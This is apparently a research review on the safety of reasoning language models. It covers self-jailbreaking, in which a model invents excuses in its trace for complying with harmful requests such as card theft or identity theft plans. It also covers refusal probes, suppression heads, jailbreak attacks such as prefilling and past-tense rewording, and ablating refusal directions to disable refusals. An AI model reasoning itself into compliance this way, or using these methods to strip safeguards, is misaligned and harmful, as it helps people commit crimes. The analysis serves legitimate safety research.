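On safety, Tu and colleagues rely mainly on studies showing that attackers can jailbreak reasoning models and that long traces expose more text. These studies, including Cisco's test of R1, examined finished models trained with SFT and reinforcement learning or with SFT alone, so they can't show what RLVR contributed. Tu and colleagues themselves say that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

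A model that learns to always attempt an answer to hard questions could still do the same with harmful ones. None of these studies tested this directly. The comparison between V3 and R1 only partly supports it, because R1 was less safe than V3 on some sets of harmful requests but safer on AirBench.

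## Models that argue themselves into complying

When a reasoning model helps with a harmful request, its trace often shows that it had already identified the harm. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes one way a model can still end up complying, by making up an excuse for the user. In one example, Yong and Bach asked a model for a plan to steal credit card details from a store's customers. The model wrote in its trace that card theft is a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing the store's defenses. The user had said nothing about security, but the model gave a plan.

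Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. The user asks plainly, and the model itself comes up with the kind of claim a user would make in an ordinary jailbreak, such as that the request is for a novel. They distinguish this from forgetting, in which further training suppresses the refusal itself. They argue that a self-jailbreaking model can still tell that it should refuse, but its reasoning overrides the refusal.

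### The excuses

The excuses resemble the ones people use to jailbreak chat models. In some traces, the model assumes the user has a legitimate job or is only curious. In others, it treats the request as hypothetical, educational or part of a story, or cites a possible benefit. One model, asked for content that would incite hatred of a religion, reasoned that working out what such content looks like could help steer a friend away from it. Another, asked how to spread fake calls from the US tax authority, suggested the user might live in a country with looser laws.

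Yong and Bach sorted 100 self-jailbreaking traces from five models by hand. The most common excuses included good intentions, hypothetical situations and possible benefits, though the mix varied by model. The models probably didn't copy these excuses from their reasoning data. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the 1,000 examples used to train one of the model families, s1.1.

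*When Models Outthink Their Safety* uses the term "self-jailbreak" more broadly than Yong and Bach do. In 57 to 59 percent of the self-jailbreaks in the five models it examined, including DeepSeek-R1, the model decided that adding a warning made it acceptable to answer, a category Yong and Bach don't have. In another 37 to 41 percent, the model reinterpreted the request as harmless, and in the rest its reasoning was contradictory.

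### How often it happens

Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. GPT-5 was given each final answer without its trace and scored it from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert, detailed help). Any score above 1 counted as unsafe. GPT-5 also searched the traces for self-jailbreaking sentences. To check these searches, Yong and Bach labeled 250 traces by hand, nearly 8,300 sentences in all. GPT-5 identified traces that contained self-jailbreaking with 93.9 percent precision and 93.0 percent recall.

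The starting models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5 percent of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60 to 95 percent. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20 to 60 percent of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. Under the paper's formal definition, these figures are shares of all answers, which would make the shares of unsafe answers somewhat higher. Either way, the judge found no excuse in many of the harmful answers, and Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms must explain those.

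*When Models Outthink Their Safety* attributes a much larger share of unsafe cases to self-jailbreaking, nearly 80 percent of those it analyzed and 93.7 percent of those from R1. Its broader definition explains part of the difference. Its prompts also came from WildJailbreak, where many users supply a fictional or professional excuse themselves. A trace that repeats the user's excuse is closer to an ordinary jailbreak.

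The low threshold in Yong and Bach's test may have raised the unsafe rates, since a score of 2 covers vague guidance or a single useful detail. The threshold probably matters little for s1.1-7B, the model they studied most closely. In a set of its self-jailbreaking responses, about 90 percent scored 3, which means they gave an accurate outline with some specific details.

The other choice was to limit traces to 500 tokens, far fewer than these models often write. Jiang and colleagues found that the R1 distillations became safer when made to think longer, so the limit may have stopped some models before they reconsidered. It may also have cut off traces before an excuse appeared, which would make self-jailbreaking look rarer than it is.

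### Which models had refusals to override

Several of these models never had safety training, so for them the jump from under 5 percent to over 60 can't be a collapse of that training. Yong and Bach list the starting models of the two R1 distillations as Qwen and Llama-3.1, but both were base models. They list UniReason's starting model as Qwen3, but Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that they trained it from Qwen3-14B-Base.

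| Reasoning model | Reasoning training | Starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | SFT | Qwen2.5-Instruct (chat) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | Llama-3.1-8B (base) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | SFT and reinforcement learning | Phi-4-mini (version not specified) |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | unknown | Qwen3-0.6B (version not specified) |
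| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | reinforcement learning | R1 distillation |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | reinforcement learning | Qwen3-14B-Base (base) |

Base models rarely refuse reliably enough to account for the figure of under 5 percent. Cho and colleagues, for instance, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful responses to 60 percent of their prompts. The figures given for the distillations' starting models therefore probably come from chat versions, whereas the distillations started from base models.

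The three s1.1 models are the clearest before-and-after cases, and they had refusals that reasoning could override. Their developers fine-tuned Qwen chat models on just 1,000 reasoning examples, mostly in science and mathematics. The 7B version then gave unsafe answers to 80.2 percent of the StrongREJECT requests.

### Whether the models still recognize harm

Yong and Bach give two reasons to think that the models can still identify harmful requests. In more than 85 percent of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. In a separate test, they asked three of the reasoning models whether each StrongREJECT request was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" for 95 to 99 percent of the requests.

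The 85 percent figure is partly circular, because the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as clearly understanding the harm and still arguing for complying. The classification test used StrongREJECT requests, which are all harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100 percent. Including harmless requests would have shown whether the models could tell the two apart.

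A model could also lose the habit of refusing harmful requests and still label them as dangerous when asked. The test therefore makes it unlikely that these models forgot what harmful requests look like, but it doesn't show that they still have a habit of refusing that the reasoning trace overrides.

### Measuring compliance and perceived harm inside the model

Yong and Bach looked for changes in the model's internal activity by measuring two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. Their method resembles the one Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction.

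They started with 100 questions from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. To find the compliance direction, they ran the questions under five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model always to help and the other always to refuse. They discarded responses that didn't follow the instruction and recorded the activity in every layer, averaged over the words of each response. The compliance direction is the average for helpful responses minus the average for refusals.

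To find the direction for perceived harmfulness, they asked the model to classify each question as safe or unsafe, and used the system prompts to push it toward one label or the other. The direction runs from "safe" to "unsafe". They took both directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which follows system prompts better than s1.1-7B, and then used them to study s1.1-7B.

At each layer, the score measures how far the model's activity points in the chosen direction:

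score = (h · v) / ‖V‖

Here h is the activity at the last token of a sentence, v is the direction at that layer, and ‖V‖ is the combined length of the directions from all layers. To measure the effect of one sentence, Yong and Bach subtracted the score before it from the score after it and averaged the difference over the layers.

The directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness are nearly independent, with an average similarity of about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the task was to classify a harmful request, pushing the model away from compliance made it refuse the task, while pushing it away from perceived harmfulness made it label the request safe.

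Yong and Bach then analyzed 102 self-jailbreaking cases that they had labeled by hand. For each self-jailbreaking sentence, they had the model rewrite it until GPT-5 no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking. The earlier text stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the sentence's effect on the model's internal state. The table shows the average change in each score.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
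| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

All six types of excuse lowered perceived harmfulness scores and raised compliance scores. Assuming good intentions lowered perceived harmfulness the most (−4.1), and assuming a hypothetical situation raised compliance the most (+4.4). Speculating about legal exceptions had the smallest effect on both.

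These measurements show changes in perceived harmfulness more reliably than its absolute level. The StrongREJECT requests scored as safe when Yong and Bach built the harmfulness direction from activity during the response, but as strongly unsafe when they built it from activity during the prompt. In the one trace they compared in detail, the score fell at self-jailbreaking sentences with both methods.

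The drop in perceived harmfulness also has a simpler interpretation. Yong and Bach built the harmfulness direction from responses that called a question safe or unsafe. A sentence suggesting that the request is for a story resembles text that calls it safe, so the score may partly reflect what the sentence says rather than a deeper change in how the model assesses the request.

### Whether the excuse causes the answer

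A model could write an excuse and then comply for some other reason. The sentence-rewriting experiment doesn't rule this out, because Yong and Bach report how it changed the internal scores but not how many final answers became safe.

Researchers steered s1.1-7B by adding a multiple of the harmfulness direction to its activity in every layer, starting right after a self-jailbreaking sentence. The larger the multiple, the more often the model refused. Subtracting the compliance direction had a similar effect. In one case, the model had reasoned that the user might just be curious and was about to explain how to build a website promoting white supremacy. With steering, its trace discussed the danger of the request instead, and it refused.

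The steering result shows that an excuse does not commit the model to complying. It is weaker evidence that the excuse caused the compliance, because strong enough steering toward refusal can make a model refuse for many reasons. Kissane and colleagues made even base models refuse by steering them. Yong and Bach also don't report testing the steering on harmless requests, so it might have made the model refuse those too.

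Another of their experiments shows more directly that the excuses can change an answer. They added sentences from s1.1-7B's traces to the StrongREJECT requests and gave the combined prompts to five chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The added sentences got past the models' refusals, including those of the Qwen model that s1.1-7B started from. But the excuses were part of the user's message, and the same words may affect a model differently when they appear in its own trace.

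Other results suggest that excuses are only part of the cause. At the last token of the request, before any trace existed, s1.1-7B already scored far higher on compliance than the Qwen chat model. Reasoning training had therefore already increased its tendency to comply. This fits other evidence that whether a model refuses is often determined early. An excuse may strengthen that existing tendency, or it may be what a model already likely to comply tends to write.

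Jiang and colleagues made the R1 distillations much safer by giving them an empty trace. Yong and Bach suggest that this worked because it prevented self-jailbreaking, since the models had no trace in which to write an excuse. But the empty trace prevented nearly all unsafe responses, while Yong and Bach found excuses in at most about 60 percent of unsafe responses. Unless GPT-5 missed many excuses, something else about normal reasoning must also make these models comply.

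### Preventing it with 50 safety examples

Yong and Bach found that a small amount of safety data prevented most of the harm. They added 50 random examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples whose traces identify a relevant usage policy and explain how to apply it, to the 1,000 reasoning examples used for s1.1-7B. They then retrained the original Qwen chat model on the combined data, and did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives the unsafe rate, in percent, with and without the 50 examples.

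| Test | Llama 8B | Llama 8B with safety data | s1.1-7B | s1.1-7B with safety data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 81.7 | 8.1 | 80.2 | 4.9 |
| Adaptive attack | 87.2 | 16.7 | 85.4 | 14.3 |
| Past-tense attack | 89.4 | 17.2 | 88.6 | 16.8 |
| Prefilling attack | 93.8 | 14.4 | 92.1 | 14.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 94.1 | 24.6 | 90.7 | 19.7 |

The past-tense attack rewords a request as a question about the past, and the prefilling attack supplies the beginning of the model's response. The 50 examples contained only plain requests, but they also gave considerable protection against these attacks. More data of the same kind helped little. A Llama model trained with the whole STAR-1 set had unsafe rates of 7.8 percent on StrongREJECT and 21.4 percent on WildJailbreak, close to the results with 50 examples.

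Training on the safety data did not noticeably reduce the Qwen-based model's scores on mathematics or graduate-level science questions. Yong and Bach did not report whether the model refused harmless requests more often, a likely side effect of training a model to look for policy violations.

In Yong and Bach's experiment, the safety data prevented the model from losing its guardrails, though they describe it as restoring them. The new model was trained on reasoning and safety together, starting from a chat model that still refused harmful requests. It never went through the stage at which s1.1-7B lost its refusals, so the result can't show whether s1.1-7B kept an underlying ability to refuse.

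About 37 percent of the Qwen-based model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace. In one example, the trace raised the possibility that the model could discuss a computer virus in a historical context, or that the user was just curious, but the model then refused. Its compliance score was lower than that of s1.1-7B, which Yong and Bach give as the reason it could refuse despite the self-jailbreaking.

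This makes it harder to use excuses as a warning sign. The 37 percent rate among safe responses falls within the 20 to 60 percent range that Yong and Bach found among unsafe ones, although they tested other models. A monitor that flagged every trace with an excuse would therefore flag many responses that end in a refusal.

### Models trained only with reinforcement learning

Yong and Bach list two of their nine models, Nemotron and UniReason, as trained only with reinforcement learning. Both gave unsafe answers at rates between 60 and 95 percent, and both self-jailbroke. This seems to contradict Cho and colleagues' finding that RLVR leaves refusals largely intact, but neither model started from a chat model.

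Yong and Bach note that Nemotron's developers trained it from an R1 distillation. It had already learned to imitate R1's traces before reinforcement learning began, so its unsafe rate reflects both kinds of training. Yong and Bach compared it with a Qwen chat model, but a comparison with the distillation would have shown what reinforcement learning added.

UniReason had no such earlier stage. Huan and colleagues trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They also made an SFT version by training the same base model on another model's reasoning traces. The two versions improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but SFT damaged instruction following, as measured by IFEval, much more than GRPO did.

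| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 13.0 | 69.2 |
| After SFT on reasoning traces | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| After reinforcement learning (UniReason) | 55.7 | 70.0 |

UniReason's word probabilities also stayed closer to those of the base model. Huan and colleagues didn't measure this on harmful requests, so its refusals might still have changed. But since reinforcement learning changed so little else outside reasoning, much of UniReason's unsafe behavior may have come from the base model, which nobody had trained to refuse. UniReason's results show that a model can self-jailbreak without imitating another model's traces, but they don't show that reinforcement learning removed any refusals.

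The tests also differed, as the two teams' results for the same pair of models show. Cho and colleagues found that harmful responses rose from 9.8 percent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 44.1 percent for s1.1-32B, which was made by giving that model reasoning training. Yong and Bach found a rise from under 5 percent to at least 60 percent. Yong and Bach's rate was lower before the reasoning training and higher after it, so a stricter or more lenient judge can't fully explain the difference.

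The prompts and their format probably account for the lower starting rate. StrongREJECT's requests are unambiguously harmful, which makes them easy for a chat model to refuse, whereas most of Cho and colleagues' prompts came from the broader BeaverTails collection. Cho and colleagues also used a bare prompt template, which may have weakened the chat model's refusals, while Yong and Bach used the system prompts that each model's developers recommend.

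The higher rate after training may be due to a difference between the judges. GPT-5 counted even vague guidance as unsafe, while the classifier that Cho and colleagues used required a clear instance of the harmful behavior. GPT-5's broader standard would raise the rate for a model that partly complies but would hardly change it for a chat model that refuses outright.

StrongREJECT might therefore also show a larger effect of RLVR than Cho and colleagues measured. Their 32-billion-parameter RLVR model would be a good one to test because it started from the same chat model as s1.1-32B.

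## When in the reasoning the decision to refuse is made or lost

In a chat model, the decision whether to refuse has to come by the first words of the answer. In a reasoning model, it could come while the model processes the request, during the trace, or as the trace ends, and researchers have found evidence for each. Yong and Bach, for example, found that s1.1-7B already leaned toward complying before it wrote any of its trace.

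### What a linear probe can show

Much of the evidence comes from linear probes. At each token, a model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Without changing the model, researchers fit w and b to examples with known outcomes, such as activity recorded just before refusals and just before helpful answers.

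If the probe predicts new examples well, the activity contains information about the outcome in a simple form. If it predicts badly, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as one of the method's main limitations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing the activity and observing the output.

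A probe can also learn the wrong pattern. If every refusal in its training examples follows a question about weapons, it may detect the topic of weapons rather than refusal. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detected harmful requests with more than 98 percent accuracy on data like their training data. Their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data.

### A refusal signal that collapses at the end

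In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, using the last token before a model's answer. The refusals were responses to harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, and the ordinary answers were responses to harmless requests. The probe was more than 95 percent accurate on examples held back from training. The researchers then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace and called its output the refusal score.

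In models that did badly on safety tests, including R1 distillations, the refusal score climbed to a plateau, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens of the trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. The plateau was about as high as in safer models from the same family. Models with better safety results, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff. Cutting the trace short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common, which is consistent with the effect of Jiang and colleagues' empty traces.

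Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse for most of the trace, until something suppresses the intention at the end. The plateau is weaker evidence for this than the cliff. All the refusal examples had harmful requests and all the others had harmless ones, so a probe that detected only harmfulness would also have scored well. The cliff shows that the probe detects something besides harmfulness at the last token, because the request is just as harmful there. But the probe was not trained on the earlier tokens that form the plateau, and a high score there may mean only that the model has recognized the request as harmful.

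A model can register that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of a medical model, signs of safety concern appeared while the model was processing all six harmful requests that it went on to answer, 11 of the 14 requests it refused, and none of 20 harmless ones.

### The attention heads behind the drop

The closing tokens of a trace are nearly the same every time, so the tokens themselves carry no information about the request. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, bring it in from earlier text. Yin and colleagues looked for heads that lower the refusal score at the cliff.

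For each head, they set the output of the other heads in its layer to zero and calculated what the remaining head would add to the model's activity, Δh. They then put that through the probe, leaving out σ:

contribution = w · Δh + b

Most heads contributed little. A small number, mainly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal, and Yin and colleagues named them refusal suppression heads. The calculation measures only a head's direct contribution, so it would miss a head that affects refusal by changing what later layers do.

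Yin and colleagues then ablated these heads, which means setting their output to zero while the model runs. Ablating 3 percent of heads brought the unsafe rate below 10 percent. Ablating 10 percent of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but they didn't generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the text incoherent.

The ablation shows that these heads affect whether the model complies, but it gives less evidence about when they do so. The published formula scales a head's output at every token, so the ablation may have changed the trace from its first sentence onward. Yin and colleagues also report no comparison with randomly chosen heads and no test on harmless requests, which the ablated models may have refused more often too. They caution that the same activity can serve several tasks and that other parts of a model can compensate for a missing head.

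### Choosing repair data by the size of the cliff

If an unsafe model already has most of what it needs to refuse, a little training might be enough to repair it. Yin and colleagues tested this with a method called Cliff-as-a-Judge, which ranks possible training examples by how far the refusal score falls:

misalignment score = refusal score at the plateau − refusal score at the end

A request that scores 0.9 at the plateau and 0.2 at the end gets 0.7. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two R1 distillations on the 700 highest-ranked examples from a set of about 40,000. The paper's abstract gives this share as 1.7 percent and its introduction as 1.3 percent. The abstract's figure fits, since 700 out of 40,000 is 1.75 percent and the results table lists a reduction of 98.3 percent.

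The next table compares this selection with using all the data, selecting unsafe cases by keyword, and selecting them with Llama Guard. The first four result columns show unsafe rates and the last two show accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, all as percentages.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama 8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen 7B |
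| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 45.4 |
| All | about 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Keywords | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 40.8 | 43.7 |
| Largest cliffs | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 41.7 | 44.7 |

Training on the 700 examples gave most of the safety benefit and lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 1 point or less, compared with 2 to 2.5 points for the full set. It isn't clear that choosing examples by cliff size was the reason, because there was no comparison with 700 random examples, and any short training run is likely to disturb other abilities less than a long one. Yong and Bach prevented most of the harm in s1.1-7B with only 50 random safety examples, though they were retraining a chat model that still refused.

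### An outcome that is predictable from the start

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, by three researchers at Princeton, puts the decision at the start of the trace. They trained a probe on the model's activity at the first token of the trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 Think 7B, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless ones. They used a vote of four safety classifiers to label each answer as a refusal or not.

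The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across models. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a request the model later refused higher than one it later answered, so guessing would give 0.5. The first word of the trace barely predicted refusal, which means the information was in the model's activity rather than the text. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at its end.

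This probe is better designed than the one behind the refusal cliff in one respect. The researchers had both refusals and answers for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and they scored the two sets separately, so a probe that only detected harm would not do well. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) also used linear probes, applying them to unfinished traces to predict whether the final answer would be safe.

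Even if a probe can predict refusal at the first token, the model may not have decided by then. For most requests, it is fairly easy to predict whether a model will refuse. A probe that detected only which requests a model usually refuses would have a high AUROC even if the reasoning trace determined the outcome of every close case.

### How much the rest of the trace changes

The Princeton researchers tested the trace's influence in three ways. In a resampling test, they generated eight traces for each request, cut each one off after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut trace. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

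4q(1 − q)

The disagreement score is 0 when all eight responses agree, 0.44 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. If a coin flip decided each response, the average would be 0.875. After the first 20 percent of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as the traces got longer. The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point.

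That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test. The paper describes sampling final responses from each cut trace, which suggests that the model answered without finishing its reasoning. If so, the agreement shows that a fifth of a trace is enough to produce a consistent answer, but not that the rest of the reasoning would not have changed it. In a separate measurement, most of the models complied somewhat more often when given more of the trace, so the later parts had some effect. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found that it made the R1 distillations safer.

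The researchers also compared responses with and without thinking, sampling 32 per request in each mode. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and the request set. Where it changed, Qwen3, OLMo and Phi mostly moved toward complying with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS moved toward refusing both. Thinking therefore shifted the models' overall willingness to comply without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Still, up to 30 percent of outcomes is a lot to change for a process that the paper describes as largely rationalization after the fact.

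In the third test, which examined apparent deliberation, three frontier models labeled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of traces contained at least one swing between the two leanings. For each swing, the researchers generated 100 final responses from the trace cut off before the swing and 100 from the trace cut off just after it.

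Between 71 and 92 percent of the swings had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three-quarters happened when at least 95 percent of responses were already ending the same way. For example, a trace might include a serious objection while the model was still almost certain to comply. Swings that did have an effect nearly always changed the refusal rate in the direction the text suggested.

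| Model | Swings per trace | Swings per trace that changed the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

GPT-OSS changed its stance least often, but more than a quarter of its changes mattered, compared with about one in twelve for Qwen3-8B. This may be because OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS to apply a safety policy in its trace. The share of changes that didn't matter is probably a little too high for all four models, because labeling errors would add false changes. In a check, all three labelers agreed on only 64 percent of the text segments.

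### Holding the trace fixed

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests the trace's influence more directly. The researchers gave four models 2,446 harmful and borderline requests, generated five traces for each request, and sampled five answers from each completed trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If a model had decided before the trace began, the scores for a request shouldn't depend on which trace preceded the answer.

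The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a request and across answers that shared a trace.

| Model | All answers to a request | Answers from the same trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation in every model, but some of this reduction would occur even if traces had no effect. Suppose one answer out of 25 complies fully and the rest refuse. The standard deviation of all 25 is about 0.20. Within the groups of five, it is 0.4 for the group with the compliant answer and 0 for the other four, so the average is 0.08. The averages therefore overstate the trace's influence, particularly for a model whose answers rarely vary.

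Individual requests give much clearer evidence. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B was asked to teach someone identity theft, it refused in every answer sampled from three of its traces and complied in every answer sampled from the other two. That split is very unlikely by chance. The request and the weights were the same throughout, so the text of the trace must have made the difference.

The researchers then took 32 such requests for the Llama distillation and 32 for GPT-OSS, cut the traces after each sentence and had the model regenerate the rest ten times. The outcome usually became fixed early in the Llama distillation, often after a single sentence, but gradually over the trace in GPT-OSS. This part of the study could not have found decisions made after the trace, because the researchers had selected requests on which the completed trace almost fully determined the answer.

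### The effect of the opening sentence

To isolate the effect of the first sentence, the researchers inserted different openings and had the Llama distillation continue 15 times from each. They then tried the same openings on the Qwen distillation. The table gives average compliance scores for some of the openings, which are paraphrased.

| Request | Opening of the trace | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
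| Identity theft | Someone is asking me how to do this | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Identity theft | I'm trying to work out how someone might do this | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website to cause panic | The user is asking me to create this | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hoax website to cause panic | I need to work out how to create this | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Plan for an eco-terrorist attack | I came across a query asking for this | 0.00 | 0.07 |
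| Plan for an eco-terrorist attack | I've been given this task | 0.93 | 1.00 |

In these examples, the models refused when the trace began by describing somebody else's request and complied when it began by treating the task as the model's own. A plausible reason is that a trace that reads like a person working on their own problem has no requester to refuse. DeepSeek deliberately put R1's early training traces into a conversational first person, which may have made such openings more common. The pattern didn't always hold, since one opening that treated the identity theft task as the model's own led to average scores of only 0.18 and 0.58.

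The openings had similar effects on both distillations, although one started from a Llama model and the other from a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that both learned the association from R1's traces, but they didn't test R1 itself.

### Removing the refusal direction

The same study tried to disable refusal from inside the models. The researchers computed a refusal direction much as Arditi and colleagues had, but from requests that a model consistently refused or consistently answered, and scaled it to length 1 to get r. They made one version from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the tokens of the trace. They then removed that direction from the activity x at every layer and token:

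x′ = x − (r · x) r

Across the four models, removing either direction lowered the refusal rate on 487 held-out requests from between 30 and 93 percent to between 0.4 and 10 percent. The side effects were larger than Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. Scores on mathematics, science and general reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent of their original value, and on a smaller set, removing the end-of-prompt direction left 40 percent of GPT-OSS's traces unfinished.

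The two directions were not very similar, which suggests that these models represent refusal differently before and during the trace. Which direction mattered more varied by model. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, removing the trace direction raised the Llama distillation's average compliance score to 0.89, while removing the end-of-prompt direction raised it to only 0.29. For the Qwen distillation, removing the end-of-prompt direction had a slightly larger effect, raising the score to 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the trace direction.

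### A collapse at the first token

A later study, *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also finds that the refusal signal collapses at the start of the trace. It compared three R1 distillations with chat models from the same families, measuring how strongly each model's activity pointed along refusal directions taken from the chat models. On harmful requests, the distillations' signal stayed fairly close to that of the chat models through the prompt, then dropped below it at the first generated token.

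This drop may reflect how traces begin more than a decision to comply. A chat model that refuses often starts with "I'm sorry", while the distillations nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright". Yang and colleagues found that the models favored these openings over refusal words whether or not they eventually refused. The Llama distillation's signal also dropped on harmless requests.

Their interventions are more informative. Forcing the trace to start with the word "Safety" lowered the unsafe rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4 to 4.5 percent for the Llama distillation and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation. Adding the refusal direction at the first token alone had a similar effect. So the start of the trace strongly influences the answer, as the experiments with opening sentences also show. Some of the gain is general caution. A longer safety phrase at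 the start raised the Llama distillation's error rate from 5.2 to 22.4 percent on XSTest, which Yang and colleagues used to measure over-refusal.

### Whether the accounts conflict

These studies seem to disagree about when a model decides, but they measured different things.

| Study | Comparison behind the probe or direction | Where the researchers took it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yin and colleagues | Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones | Last token before the answer |
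| *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* | Refused and answered requests, both harmful and harmless | First token of the trace |
| *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* | Refused and answered requests, all harmful or borderline | End of the prompt, or the whole trace |
| Yang and colleagues | Chat models with and without the attention heads most important for refusal | Harmful requests, averaged over tokens |

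They also mostly used different models. The cliff appeared in R1 distillations but barely in Phi-4-Reasoning, one of the four models in the Princeton study. That study's main results don't include R1 distillations. Its appendix adds two, but reports only how much their activity differed between eventual refusals and eventual answers at each point in the trace. In both, as in the main four, the difference was large at the start, smaller in the middle and large again at the end.

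This pattern is consistent with the refusal cliff. If traces that end in compliance closely resemble traces that end in refusal until the last tokens, a probe would give both a high refusal score in the middle and separate them only at the end. But the two groups may also look less distinct in the middle just because traces discuss different things there, while their first and last tokens are formulaic. The Princeton measure divides the gap between the groups by the variation within them, so more varied text would lower the measure.

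A model could also decide whether to refuse in the first sentence of its reasoning and still show a cliff. The probe used to measure the cliff is most reliable just before the answer, when the model is preparing to refuse or help, so a sudden fall there may reflect a decision the model made earlier in the trace. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning turned harmful, its answer tended to be harmful too, which also suggests that the last tokens seldom reverse the course of the reasoning.

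The R1 distillations may sometimes decide whether to refuse only after the trace ends. Even with the completed trace fixed, their compliance scores varied by 0.11 to 0.12 on average, compared with almost nothing for GPT-OSS. Part of this variation is in how detailed the harmful answers were, but the models probably hadn't decided on some requests when the trace ended. To test whether the cliff causes compliance or is only a sign of it, one could take completed traces that normally lead to compliance and ablate the suppression heads only at the closing tokens. If the model then refused, the cliff would be a cause.

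### Forgotten or overridden

For the R1 distillations, the evidence suggests that refusal was overridden rather than completely forgotten. The same model refused or complied with the same request depending on how its trace began, so it could still refuse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of these distillations were unsafe on WildJailbreak only when they wrote a trace. Jiang and colleagues had found the same pattern using empty traces.

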